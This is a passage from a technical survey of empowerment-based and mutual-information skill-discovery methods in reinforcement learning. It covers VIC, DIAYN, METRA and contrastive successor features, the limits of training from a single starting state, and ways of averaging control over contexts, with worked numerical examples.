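Three methods established this way of training between 2015 and 2018: Mohamed and Rezende's variational information maximisation, Gregor and colleagues' Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues' DIAYN (*Diversity is All You Need*, 2018). They differ in the channel's input, its output and the policy's reward.

| Method | Input | Outcome | Reward for the policy |
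|---|---|---|---|
| Variational information maximisation | A fixed sequence of actions | The final state | The estimated empowerment of the states it moves to |
| VIC | A skill code, from a distribution that may also be trained | The final state | log q − log p, once, when the skill ends |
| DIAYN | A skill code, always from a uniform distribution | Every state along the way | log q − log p at every step, plus a bonus for random actions |

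Mohamed and Rezende wanted a replacement for Blahut–Arimoto that needed less computation. In their method, a decoder network infers the action sequence from the first and last states, a second network learns which sequences to try, and a third learns to output a state's empowerment directly. The agent then moves towards states with high values. They tested the estimate on grid worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute empowerment exactly. With images as input and a horizon of five steps, the networks placed the peaks of empowerment in the same locations as the exact method. In a world with two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90. This suggests that the estimates were somewhat off but followed the right pattern, which is what matters for an agent that only compares neighbouring states.

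That agreement did not extend to harder dynamics. Zhao and colleagues later compared Latent-GCE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and a 2019 successor. All three kept a ball near the middle of a box, where it has the most freedom to move, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum upright. A valid lower bound helps little if the gap between it and the true empowerment varies from state to state, because the agent may then move towards states where the decoder happens to be good.

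Gregor and colleagues replaced scripts with skills that react to what the agent observes. To get around problems in training these skills, they also built a second version without separate skill codes. Its decoder infers each action from the observations so far and the final observation. Because actions are concrete targets, this decoder can learn from any experience, including random behaviour. In a noisy four-room world 25 cells wide, agents that could react had control equivalent to 45.9 distinguishable states after 25 steps, compared with 4.7 for agents that followed scripts.

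Another test had a known answer. The agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but each time the environment drew a random image of the resulting digit. Billions of image pairs were possible, but the agent could control only which of the 100 digit combinations appeared. The trained agent reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 states, so it had learned to treat different drawings of the same digit as one outcome, even though its decoder never received the digits' labels.

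Eysenbach and colleagues made the skill-code version practical with neural networks in a method called DIAYN. Its decoder scores every state the agent visits, so the policy gets feedback throughout an episode. The bonus for random actions pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts erratically is identifiable only if it stays well away from the others. They also fixed the distribution of skills so that each was equally likely to be sampled. When they ran VIC with a trained distribution on a simulated two-legged runner, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive skills came up more often, got more practice and became even more distinctive. With the fixed distribution, DIAYN kept practising all of its skills, and the runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips.

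DIAYN's decoder, however, receives only the agent's current state, so it measures how well a skill can be identified without knowing the starting state. If a robot starts in a random position and one of its skills is to walk three steps north, its final position alone reveals little about the skill, but its starting and final positions together would reveal it exactly.

The type of decoder also shapes what the agent learns. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary goal-reaching is a special case of empowerment training, in which the skill code is a target state and the decoder is a fixed Gaussian centred on the agent's current state. The log probability of the target is then minus its squared distance from the current state, up to scale and a constant. Because the decoder cannot adapt,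 the bound is usually very loose, but the reward function stays the same throughout training. The Gaussian's widths can instead be learned. In a simulation where random wind disturbed one of two directions of movement, the learned width was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one, so the agent prioritised the part of the target it could reliably reach.

A network can also predict in the other direction, from skill to outcome. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for learning reusable behaviours, describes one such method, DADS. It rewards a skill when a network given the skill as input predicts the next state better than a network without it. The resulting skills have predictable effects, which makes them easier to plan with. But the score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, because errors in the second network inflate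 it.

### Distance-based and contrastive training

Mutual information stops growing once an observer can tell the skills apart. Four skills carry 2 bits whether they end a centimetre apart or in different rooms, as long as the sensor can separate them. A decoder-based reward therefore does little to encourage an agent to travel farther. Lintunen warns that without well-chosen features, such agents may learn trivially different skills, with no visible difference in behaviour.

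Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) responded in *METRA* by replacing the KL divergence in the mutual information objective with a Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart outcomes are. They measure distance as the minimum number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This depends on the environment's dynamics and not on how the state is encoded, so it also makes sense for camera images, where comparing pixels would mean little.

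In practice, METRA trains an encoder φ that maps each state to a point in a small space, and treats the skill code z as a direction in that space. The policy's reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is the distance it has moved in direction z. The encoder trains to make the same quantity large, under the constraint that states one step apart map to points at most 1 apart. Without the constraint, it could raise the score simply by stretching the space. Over an episode the rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, so only the start and the end matter. If z has length 1, an agent can earn at most 50 in 50 steps, and one that wobbles on the spot earns almost nothing, however recognisable its wobble. At the time, METRA was the first reward-free method to learn varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid from images.

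Zheng and colleagues then argued that much of METRA's success has an explanation in terms of mutual information after all. Their argument uses contrastive training, in which a network learns to give matching pairs a higher score than mismatched ones. Here a matching pair is a transition from s to s′ together with the skill z that produced it. A mismatched pair combines the same transition with a randomly drawn skill z′. Any such score f defines a decoder:

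q(z | s, s′) = p(z) exp f(s, s′, z) / average over z′ of exp f(s, s′, z′).

Substituting this decoder into the Barber–Agakov bound, in nats, gives

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ average of f(s, s′, z) − average of log [average over z′ of exp f(s, s′, z′)].

The first term rewards high scores for matching pairs, and the second penalises high scores for all pairs. If there are four equally likely skills, and the true one always scores 2.48 while the others score 0, the decoder gives the true skill a probability of 0.8. The bound is then 1.68 bits, as in the earlier example.

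If we choose f = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, the first term of the contrastive bound is exactly what METRA's encoder maximises. Zheng and colleagues noticed that METRA's implementation enforces its distance limit only on average over transitions, not for each pair of neighbouring states. In a simulated ant trained for 20 million steps, the average squared distance was 0.99, but individual values varied widely. They prove that a penalty on this average, though it looks different, approximates the bound's second term. When they replaced METRA's encoder objective with the contrastive one, the ant covered as much ground as before.

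Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), uses the contrastive bound directly. The reward is the dot product of the change in φ with z. To train the policy, one network therefore predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, and the dot product of that vector with z gives the expected return. Across six simulated control tasks, CSF performed roughly as well as METRA with fewer components.

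The experiments give less support to the idea that the policy should maximise mutual information. CSF, like METRA, rewards the policy with only the first term of the bound. When Zheng and colleagues added the second term, so that the policy maximised the full bound, CSF failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the dot product with other scoring functions, even though the bound holds for any of them. They interpret the successful reward as a lower bound on a different quantity, the information between skills and transitions minus the information that transitions carry about the change in φ. Researchers still disagree about whether mutual information alone can yield many skills. Without the second term, the reward also no longer measures information. A high return in CSF or METRA therefore shows that the agent moves far in the directions it is given, but not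 how many bits of control it has.

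## Why maximising control from one starting context falls short

Each round of the training loop begins with a starting context, and most skill-learning methods use the same one every time. Ji and colleagues point out that the resulting skills are specific to that starting state. There are four objections to this practice, and the evidence for them varies in strength: maximising control from one start leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined, provides no way to compare starting points, does not train an encoder to tell them apart, and may reward control over something trivial.

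### Behaviour in other contexts

Imagine three rooms, each with a lamp and the same three switches. In room 1 only switch 1 lights the lamp, in room 2 only switch 2, and in room 3 only switch 3. The lamp stays lit only while the agent holds down that room's working switch. The agent presses one switch and senses whether the lamp is lit, so it can have at most 1 bit of control in any room.

Let p_i be the probability that the agent presses switch i. In room i the lamp lights with probability p_i, and the choice of switch fully determines whether it lights, so the information is H₂(p_i), the entropy of a coin with that bias. In room 1 this is highest when p₁ is one half, however the agent divides the other half between switches 2 and 3. Two ways of choosing switches that are equally good in room 1 can therefore give quite different amounts of information in the other rooms.

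| How often the agent presses each switch | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 1 and 2 half the time each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Switch 1 half the time, switches 2 and 3 a quarter each | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |

The second habit gives some control in every room and a higher average over the three, but training in room 1 alone provides no basis for preferring it. An algorithm may still arrive at it by accident. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does so because switches 2 and 3 both leave room 1 dark and it treats them alike. It would still arrive at the second habit if room 3 did not exist, even though the first would then be better.

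When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour in states it never visits during training does not affect its score and depends on how the network happens to generalise. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reports a related effect in a simulated corridor, where moving the starting position changed which skills the existing methods learned.

### Poor coverage of the environment

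The main complaint in that paper was that skills reach too little of the environment. In a maze with several rooms, the standard methods learned skills that stayed in the first room. Campos and colleagues traced this to the reward. With N equally likely skills, skill z_i receives

r = log [p(s | z_i) / ((1/N) Σ p(s | z_j))]

for visiting state s, where the sum runs over all the skills. If only skill i ever goes there, the ratio is N and the reward is log N, or 2 bits for four skills. In a state that no skill has visited, all the probabilities approach zero together, the ratio approaches 1 and the reward approaches zero. An untrained decoder discourages exploration for a similar reason, but this problem remains even with perfect estimates of where each skill goes.

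A limit on the number of skills makes this problem worse. *CIC* (2022) describes an agent with four skills in a grid of 100 cells. If each skill steps to a different neighbouring cell, an observer can identify the skill with certainty. The agent has then reached the maximum of 2 bits that four skills allow, so it has no incentive to visit the rest of the grid. With 100 skills it could assign one to every cell, but *CIC* considers this a fault too, because the agent would only memorise the environment. Klyubin and colleagues' definition of empowerment does not fix the number of skills, so an agent that used only the four neighbouring cells would fall well short of the maximum at longer horizons.

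*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) identifies another difficulty. Early in training, all the skills tend to end near the starting state, so the decoder cannot tell them apart and gives nearly all of them low rewards. The policy then changes little, which gives the decoder little new to learn from. The paper's method trains the agent to reach goals within a region that grows as its ability improves, and stacks several such policies so that the higher ones set goals for the lower ones. A simulated ant with four levels learned skills covering an area more than 100 times as large as in earlier work. The method still computes empowerment for one starting state at a time, and it needs a model of the environment's dynamics.

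That result suggests that poor coverage is largely an optimisation problem, and that a better method can reduce it without changing what the agent maximises. A fixed start does make the problem harder, because the agent sees distant states only if its own behaviour takes it there. Campos and colleagues first chose which states the skills should cover, then trained skills to reach them. This works only if the agent has some other way to find those states.

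### How many skills one start distribution supports

Even with perfect optimisation, skills that maximise mutual information do not cover every task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved this by describing each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted. Each policy is then a point with one coordinate per state. Any mixture of achievable points is also achievable, so together the points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, some corner earns the most, and every corner is best for some such reward.

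The skills that maximise mutual information also lie at corners, so each is optimal for some task, but there are few of them. At the maximum, all the skills in use have the same KL divergence from the pooled distribution, since otherwise the agent could gain information by using the more distinctive ones more often. Each skill therefore adds one equation. With |S| states, the unknowns are the |S| − 1 free numbers in the pooled distribution and the shared divergence, so |S| skills are enough to fix them all. A further skill could satisfy its equation only by coincidence, and barring such coincidences, the agent learns at most |S| distinct skills. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, the agent learns at most 10 skills, while the polytope can have up to 1,048,576 corners. A larger or continuous set of skill codes only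 produces duplicates.

The number can be lower still, and Eysenbach and colleagues found an environment with three states in which the optimum uses only two skills. Suppose an agent can follow any of three policies or mix them. The first spends 90% of its time in the garden and 5% each in the kitchen and the cellar. The second spends 90% in the kitchen and 5% in each of the other two. The third spends 40% in the garden, 40% in the kitchen and 20% in the cellar. If the agent uses the first two equally often, each diverges from their average distribution by 0.67 bits, while the third diverges from it by only 0.20 bits. Using the third would reduce the mutual information between skills and states, so the optimum leaves it out. Yet if a later task rewards time in the cellar, the third policy receives four times as much reward as either of the others or any mixture of them.

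Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a result in favour of these methods. Suppose an agent starts with some distribution over states, learns what the reward is, and then adapts. Its total cost is

(best possible return − return after adapting) + D(new distribution ‖ initial distribution),

where the KL divergence stands for the effort of changing its behaviour. If an adversary picks the reward, the initial distribution with the lowest cost is the pooled distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. The reason is that maximising mutual information also places the pool so that the farthest achievable policy is as close to it as possible, much as one might site a fire station to shorten the longest journey. In the example, the best starting point is an even mixture of the first two policies, even though neither of them suits a task in the cellar.

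The guarantee depends on an idealised learner that can search directly over distributions of states, which Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call somewhat unrealistic. They also assume that different skills can use entirely different parameters, whereas in practice the skills share a network. And both of their results apply to a given distribution of starting states, because the time ρ(s′) that a policy spends in a state s′ must satisfy

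ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states, ρ(s, a) is the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Changing p₀ changes the polytope, so skills that were optimal for one start need not be optimal for another.

A broad distribution of starting states also supports at most |S| skills, so varying the start does not remove the limit. The agent can learn more skills if it knows where it started, because each starting state has its own polytope and can have its own set of skills.

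### No basis for comparing starting points

An agent trained in room 1 learns that it can have 1 bit of control there. If the lamp in room 3 were broken, the agent would have no control in that room, but its score in room 1 would be the same, so it would not learn from its training to avoid room 3.

Testing the skills from room 1 in the other rooms does not solve the problem, because it measures how well those skills transfer (their effective empowerment in the new rooms) rather than how much control the rooms offer. An agent that presses only switches 1 and 2 scores 1 bit in room 2 and zero in room 3, whether or not the lamp in room 3 works. To compare the rooms fairly, the agent would have to train skills for each one. Ji and colleagues describe the search for the most empowered state in this way, with the agent maximising effective empowerment separately at every possible starting state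 and then looking for the state with the highest value.

This matters only if the agent can choose where to go. Ji and colleagues ran experiments on agents that seek out empowered states. They left standard skill-learning methods out of the comparison because those methods train skills from a fixed distribution of starting states and do not learn a policy for reaching better ones.

### No reason to tell starting points apart

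If the agent can tell which room it is in, it can press that room's switch half the time and have 1 bit of control in every room. If its encoder gives all three rooms the same representation, it has to use the same action probabilities in each. It then can't have 1 bit in all three, because each switch would need a probability of one half, and those probabilities would add up to 1.5. An encoder that distinguishes the rooms therefore helps an agent that can start in any of them, but not one that always starts in room 1, which gets its full bit either way.

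Levy and colleagues describe the same effect for an agent that moves around a room and senses its position. If its encoder gives the top left and bottom right corners the same representation, the agent has to use similar skills in both, and in each corner some of those skills push it against the same wall. With separate representations, it can learn to move down and right from the top left corner, and up and left from the bottom right. If every episode began in the centre, confusing the two corners as starting points would do no harm.

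Training from one starting state still teaches an encoder to make some distinctions. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, consider a decoder that encodes the starting state and the outcome separately. They assume that the encoders keep only what helps to identify the skill. Two starting states then share a representation exactly when every outcome gives the same evidence about the skill whichever of the two the agent started from. If there is only one starting state, its encoder can output a constant. The outcome encoder still has to distinguish outcomes that different skills lead to, and the policy has to recognise any situation along the way where a skill requires a different action.

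Using one starting context also limits the coverage of outcomes. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, in deterministic settings, the outcome encoder distinguishes all states that differ in ways relevant to control, provided that for any two such states there is some starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. With only one starting point, the agent must be able to reach every such state from there in the same number of steps, which would be possible in few large environments.

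### Control over something trivial

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to operate and gives immediate, predictable feedback. This is plausible because a dial with 128 settings provides 7 bits of control in one action, while the best cell in Klyubin and colleagues' maze provided only 6.41 bits over ten steps. Belikov also imagines a robot that writes random symbols in a notebook, since anyone who reads the notebook later can recover all of its choices. Two agents can likewise reward each other by exchanging arbitrary messages, as long as each replies predictably.

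In principle, control over a dial adds to other forms of control. If the agent has time to set the dial and then walk to any of 64 places, it has 7 + 6 = 13 bits of empowerment, so an agent that maximised empowerment exactly would do both. It may stay with the dial if the horizon is too short for anything else, if training settles on the easiest source of reward, or if the agent has too few skills. An agent with 128 skills, for example, can use all of them on the dial and reach its highest possible score without moving.

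Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can solve this, and proposes limiting the energy available in the environment. Every action would use some energy, and when an agent ran low, its movements would become noisy or some of its actions would be disabled. This would reduce its empowerment, so it would have to leave the dial to recharge. Competing agents might also disturb it, although they might instead settle on one toy each. Belikov proposes these ideas as experiments and does not report results. Ji and colleagues instead restrict which variables count as outcomes.

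Training from many contexts only partly prevents fixation. If the dial is in one room and the agent often starts elsewhere, it has to learn other skills to score well. But a notebook that the agent carries offers the same control in every context, so averaging over contexts does not discourage its use. Fixation is therefore a reason to object mainly to the choice of outcome, and only secondarily to the use of a single starting context.

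### When a fixed start is enough

A fixed start is simpler because there is only one channel to maximise. The decoder also does not need the starting state as an input, so DIAYN can omit it without harm. If a factory robot returns to the same position before every job, measuring its control from anywhere else may have little practical value.

A single start can also lead to other contexts. Suppose the agent begins in a corridor, has time to enter any of three rooms and press a switch, and senses both the room and the lamp. It can then produce six outcomes, a lit or a dark lamp in each room, which amount to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of control. To produce all six, it has to learn the right switch for each room, so maximising control from the corridor teaches it the switches for rooms 2 and 3, which training in room 1 alone would not. This works only if the agent chooses the room itself and the horizon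 is long enough. If the environment assigns the room, the agent needs to be able to exert control in whichever room it is given.

Training from varied starts can also weaken the learning signal. In *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated ant with a version of DADS and changed how often it switched to a new skill. When it kept one skill for a full episode of 200 steps, it learned varied ways of moving. When it switched every 1, 5 or 20 steps, so that each skill began where the last one ended, the skills became less diverse. Their explanation is that in a full episode from a fixed start, the agent can associate all the states it visits with one skill, whereas after many short runs from arbitrary states it associates every state with every skill. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of varied starts, because frequent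 switching also gives each skill less time to have a distinctive effect.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless wanted agents that could learn without a fixed start, because a robot working outside the laboratory often has nobody to put it back in position. They trained a second policy to choose which skills to practise in each state. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent has to make simple tools before it can make better ones, agents that chose skills without regard to the state performed significantly worse, even at the end of training.

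## Averaging control over many contexts

An agent that may start in any of several contexts needs an objective that covers them all. The natural choice is to average empowerment over the contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs. But empowerment is a maximum, so the result depends on whether we maximise before or after averaging. It also depends on who knows which context the agent is in.

### Three quantities and their order

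Let C be the context, which takes the value c with probability p(c). As before, A is the action and S is the outcome, and p(s | a, c) is the probability of outcome s after action a in context c.

Average empowerment allows a different distribution over actions in each context and then averages the results:

E_avg = Σ p(c) max over p(a) of I(A;S | C = c).

A stricter version requires one distribution for all contexts, although whoever interprets the outcome still knows the context:

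E_shared = max over p(a) of Σ p(c) I(A;S | C = c).

Context-free empowerment blurs the channels into one, p(s | a) = Σ p(c) p(s | a, c), and takes the capacity of the result:

E_free = max over p(a) of I(A;S).

In the example of three rooms, each with a different switch that works the lamp, these three quantities are 1, 0.92 and 0 bits if the rooms are equally likely. An agent that knows its room gets the full 1 bit in every room. If it must use one distribution for all rooms, it does best by pressing each switch with probability 1/3. The lamp then lights a third of the time, so someone who knows the room gets H₂(1/3) = 0.92 bits about the agent's choice from seeing the lamp. If nobody knows the room, every switch lights the lamp with probability 1/3, so seeing the lamp gives no information about the choice.

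The order is the same in every environment: E_free ≤ E_shared ≤ E_avg. For the second inequality, take the distribution that achieves E_shared. In each context it gives at most that context's own maximum, so its average is at most E_avg. For the first, take the distribution that achieves E_free. The agent chooses its action independently of the context, so the identity behind the convexity of mutual information applies:

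I(A;S | C) = I(A;S) + I(A;C | S).

The last term cannot be negative, so the same distribution carries at least as much information when the context is known as when it is not. The best shared distribution carries at least as much as this one does.

The restriction in E_shared applies to actions, not to skill codes. Ji and colleagues draw codes from the same uniform distribution in every starting state, so a code carries no information about the start. A policy that recognises the room can still map one code to switch 1 in room 1 and switch 2 in room 2. If it always maps a second code to a switch that does not work, it achieves the full 1 bit.

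### How much knowing the context is worth

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separates two benefits of knowing the context. Knowing it helps an agent interpret outcomes, which accounts for the increase from E_free to E_shared, and choose actions, which accounts for the increase from E_shared to E_avg. He proves that the benefit from interpretation, I(A;C | S), cannot exceed the information the context carries about the state of the world, but he finds no such limit on the total benefit.

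A larger control panel shows why the total can be higher. Suppose two equally likely rooms each have 32 buttons and 16 lamps. In room 1, buttons 1 to 16 each light a different lamp and the others do nothing. In room 2, buttons 17 to 32 light the lamps instead. Identifying the room takes 1 bit of information.

| Who knows the room | Quantity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | E_free | 2 bits |
| Only whoever interprets the outcome | E_shared | 3 bits |
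| The agent as well | E_avg | 4.09 bits |

When nobody knows the room, half of all presses have no effect, so the agent gets only 2 of the 4 bits that 16 lamps could carry. When the agent knows the room, it can produce 17 outcomes (any one lamp or none), which gives it log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits. Knowing the room, which is 1 bit of information, therefore adds 2.09 bits of control. Interpretation supplies 1 bit of that gain, the most that Capdepuy's bound allows, and the rest comes from pressing buttons that work.

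Knowing the context can also add nothing to an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy describes a corridor of two cells in which an agent can move left, move right or stay, and senses its exact position. Moving left always ends in the left cell and moving right in the right cell, so the agent has 1 bit whether or not it knows where it started. In a corridor of three cells, an agent that is equally likely to start at either end has 1 bit if it knows the start and 0.58 bits if it does not. It could choose left and right equally often at either end, so the whole loss comes from interpreting the result. If the agent ends in the middle cell, it may have moved right from the left end or left from the right end.

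### Partial knowledge

Agents usually know something about their context but not everything. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that can tell only whether it is north or south of some landmark. They write R for the full state of the world and K for what the agent can recognise of it, and define contextual empowerment as

E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k),

where E(k) is the capacity of the channel after blurring together all the states that k leaves open. It lies between the two extremes:

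E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R).

For example, suppose the agent in the three rooms can tell only whether it is in room 1. In room 1, its empowerment is 1 bit. In the other two rooms, switch 1 never lights the lamp, while switches 2 and 3 each light it half the time, which gives a capacity of 0.32 bits. The average over the three rooms is 0.55 bits.

Salge and colleagues define a minimal optimal context as the K with the lowest entropy among those that achieve E(K) = E(R). If we add a fourth room with the same wiring as room 1 but different wallpaper, the minimal context has the same value in both rooms. In the two-cell corridor, the minimal context is a constant. Two places that look different may therefore not need different representations, because the distinctions an agent needs depend on what its actions do. Several minimal contexts may exist, and the definition does not include a method for an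 agent to find one.

An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go also needs some context. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, point out that context-free empowerment describes only an agent's general ability to affect what it senses. It is a single number for the whole world, so the agent cannot use it to choose between moves.

### Building a context from sensor data

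A robot has no list of the contexts it might be in. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tested whether a robot could construct a useful context from its own actions and sensor readings. They laid a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and had it tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infrared sensor in the head, with a range of less than a metre, then measured the distance to whatever was in front. After every 200 actions they put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions, and the recording lasted 1,000 actions.

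They then searched for a context automaton, a small machine that updates an internal state from each action and sensor reading. It had only two states, and the search favoured automata that raised the robot's contextual empowerment. No information about the book entered the search. The figures depended on how finely the researchers divided the tilts and distances:

| Context used | Empowerment across the different divisions |
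|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 bits |
| Whether the book was there | 0.61 to 2.15 bits |
| State of the evolved automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 bits |

When knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find an automaton that did nearly as well as direct knowledge of it. The automaton detected the book indirectly, because the book changed how head movements affected the sensor reading. The setting was favourable, though, because only one thing in the robot's surroundings changed, and it had two conditions, matching the automaton's two states.

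Capdepuy applied the method to an agent on an 8 by 8 grid that could sense only whether a wall was immediately beside it. Without a context, its one-step empowerment was 0.25 bits. The best six-state automaton raised this to 0.42 bits, and its states corresponded to rough locations, with almost one for each corner. This search had to run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for every state of every candidate. Capdepuy also tried scoring candidates by I(A;C | S), which requires that algorithm only once. This made evaluation 7.55 times faster, and the average gain after 1,000 candidates was the same, about 0.09 bits.

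The best automaton from the faster search reached 0.53 bits, but it recorded mainly the agent's horizontal position. Capdepuy attributed this to sampling noise, which had tilted the context-free distribution towards left and right moves, so the score favoured contexts that helped to interpret those moves. Neither search was exhaustive, or the slower one should have found the better automaton too. More recent methods learn a context with a neural encoder instead of searching over automata.

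### Fitting sensors and actuators to a context

An agent can gain empowerment by changing its body as well as by recognising more contexts. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an unbounded grid with a signal source at the centre, whose strength fell with distance. The agent could stay still or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it and indicated which one received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the detectors to maximise four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector used.

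They ran the algorithm separately for starting positions from 0 to 20 cells away from the source. Up to 11 cells, the best sensors were compact clusters that measured the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells onwards, they were arcs, which measured only its direction. Arcs had already appeared in the evolving population at shorter distances but scored lower there, so the change came from one design outscoring another rather than from clusters gradually deforming into arcs.

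In earlier experiments, the same researchers kept the sensor fixed and evolved the actuator, which was a set of cells the agent could jump to. Many different actuators reached the same empowerment. The researchers explain that an agent can choose freely among its actions and so make up for differences between actuators, whereas a sensor can only extract what the environment provides. They expect energy requirements and mechanical limits to narrow the range of actuators in real animals.

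Each of these sensors suited one starting position. An animal has to use the same eyes wherever it goes, so Salge and colleagues propose that evolution tends to raise average empowerment. They suggest testing this by evolving simulated agents for some other objective and checking whether their average empowerment rises anyway. If a single sensor had to serve at every distance from the source, the best choice would depend on the weights in the average. If the agent spent most of its time far away, an arc might have the highest average even though it does worse nearby.

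### Hidden conditions and information gathering

In Klyubin and colleagues' definition, a context can include anything the agent's actions do not influence, even if the agent cannot observe it directly. Examples include the friction of a floor, the layout of a maze and the wiring of a lamp.

Suppose the floor of the open grid cell is dry in half of all episodes and so slippery in the other half that the agent always lands at random. One-step empowerment is 2.32 bits on the dry floor and zero on the slippery one, so the average is 1.16 bits. If nobody knows which floor it is, the channel averaged over both floors is the same as that of a floor where the agent slips on half its moves, and its capacity is only 0.55 bits. The agent would choose its moves in the same way whether or not the friction is known, so knowing it helps only by showing which readings to ignore.

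The agent has more to gain with wiring, because it can find out which switch works. Suppose it is in one of the three rooms and can't tell which, but sees the lamp after each press. Only the lamp's final state counts as the outcome, and whoever interprets it does not know the room.

| Presses | Highest chance of ending lit | Highest chance of ending dark | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 bits |
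| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

With a single press, every switch has the same odds of lighting the lamp, so the agent has no control. With two presses, the agent can use a skill for lighting the lamp, in which it first tries switch 1. If the lamp lights, which happens a third of the time, the agent keeps holding the switch. Otherwise it tries switch 2, which is now right half the time, so it succeeds with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. A skill for leaving the lamp dark always works, because the agent can finish on a switch it knows is wrong. If the agent uses the lighting skill about 42% of the time, the two skills give it 0.47 bits of control.

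With three presses, the agent can try switches 1 and 2, and if both fail it knows that switch 3 must work. It can then produce either outcome with certainty. It needs to remember which switches it has tried, or at least see which one it is holding. A script of any length would leave it with zero bits, because the final state of the lamp depends only on the last press and a script cannot adapt that press to what happened earlier. The agent learns about the room because it cannot otherwise control the lamp, even though no term in the objective rewards learning.

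Agents trained in this way do not always gather the information available to them. Viteri and colleagues prove this for DIAYN in an environment with one unknown bit. From the starting state, a "read" action leads to a state that reveals the bit, while two "label" actions each lead to a state of their own regardless of the bit. The agent then stays in whichever state it reaches. It has two equally likely skills, and DIAYN's objective is highest when the final state identifies the skill with certainty. This requires that the two skills never begin with the same action, so at most one of them can read. An agent that picks a skill at random therefore learns the bit with probability at most 1/2. The probability can also be zero, since two skills that use only the label actions are just as easy to tell apart.

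The main difference from the three rooms is whether the hidden fact affects the outcomes the agent is trying to control. The wiring decides what each switch does to the lamp, while the unknown bit has no effect on the label actions. Similarly, the buttons on the machine with the alarm control the digit on the display whether or not the alarm will ever ring. Testing a switch also leaves the agent free to act on the result, whereas reading the bit uses up its only useful move. The number of skills matters too. With three skills in the same environment, DIAYN's objective would require one of them to read the bit, because there are only three first actions to divide among them. The agent would then learn the bit exactly a third of the time.

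The agent's incentive to explore also depends on whether the decoder receives the context, which here is the room. If it doesn't, testing the switches raises the agent's score from 0 to 1 bit. If it does, the agent can already score 0.92 bits with one untested press, so testing adds at most 0.08 bits.

### Who chooses the contexts

Every average so far has used some distribution p(c). In a simulator, a designer can set p(c) by deciding where episodes start, which mazes to generate or how much to vary the friction. Outside a simulator, p(c) depends partly on the agent. In the three-cell corridor, average empowerment is 1 bit for an agent that is always at one of the ends and 1.58 bits for one that is always in the middle. As Capdepuy points out, the agent's own behaviour determines how often it is in each position.

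An agent can therefore raise its average without learning any new skill, by spending more time where control is easy. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, point out that this is the only way an agent with a fixed body and environment can increase its potential empowerment. Effective empowerment can also rise through better skills. If it rises during training while the agent is free to choose its contexts, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent's skills have improved or it has moved somewhere easier.

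Ji and colleagues deliberately let the agent shape the distribution of starting states. During data collection, the agent first follows a policy that seeks states with high potential empowerment, then starts to practise a skill at what they call the switch state. It therefore learns skills in places it can reach, and no designer has to list the starting states. However, places it rarely visits count for little in the average. A method of this kind could also reinforce its own mistakes, because an agent that has not yet learned to use a room may underestimate the room's potential empowerment, stay away and never get the practice needed to correct the estimate.

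The weights matter less when contexts differ little in empowerment, as they do at long horizons. Schneider and colleagues found that 32-step empowerment was nearly the same in every cell of their grid, so the average barely depends on the distribution of starting cells. To keep the differences between cells visible, they add up empowerment over many horizons and give the longer ones less weight.

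Comparing two trained agents on the same fixed set of contexts avoids these complications, whatever distribution each one trained on.

### What an average can hide

An average of 0.9 bits over ten rooms could mean 0.9 bits in every room, or 1 bit in nine rooms and none in the tenth. The obvious alternative is to maximise control in the worst context instead:

max over p(a) of min over c of I(A;S | C = c).

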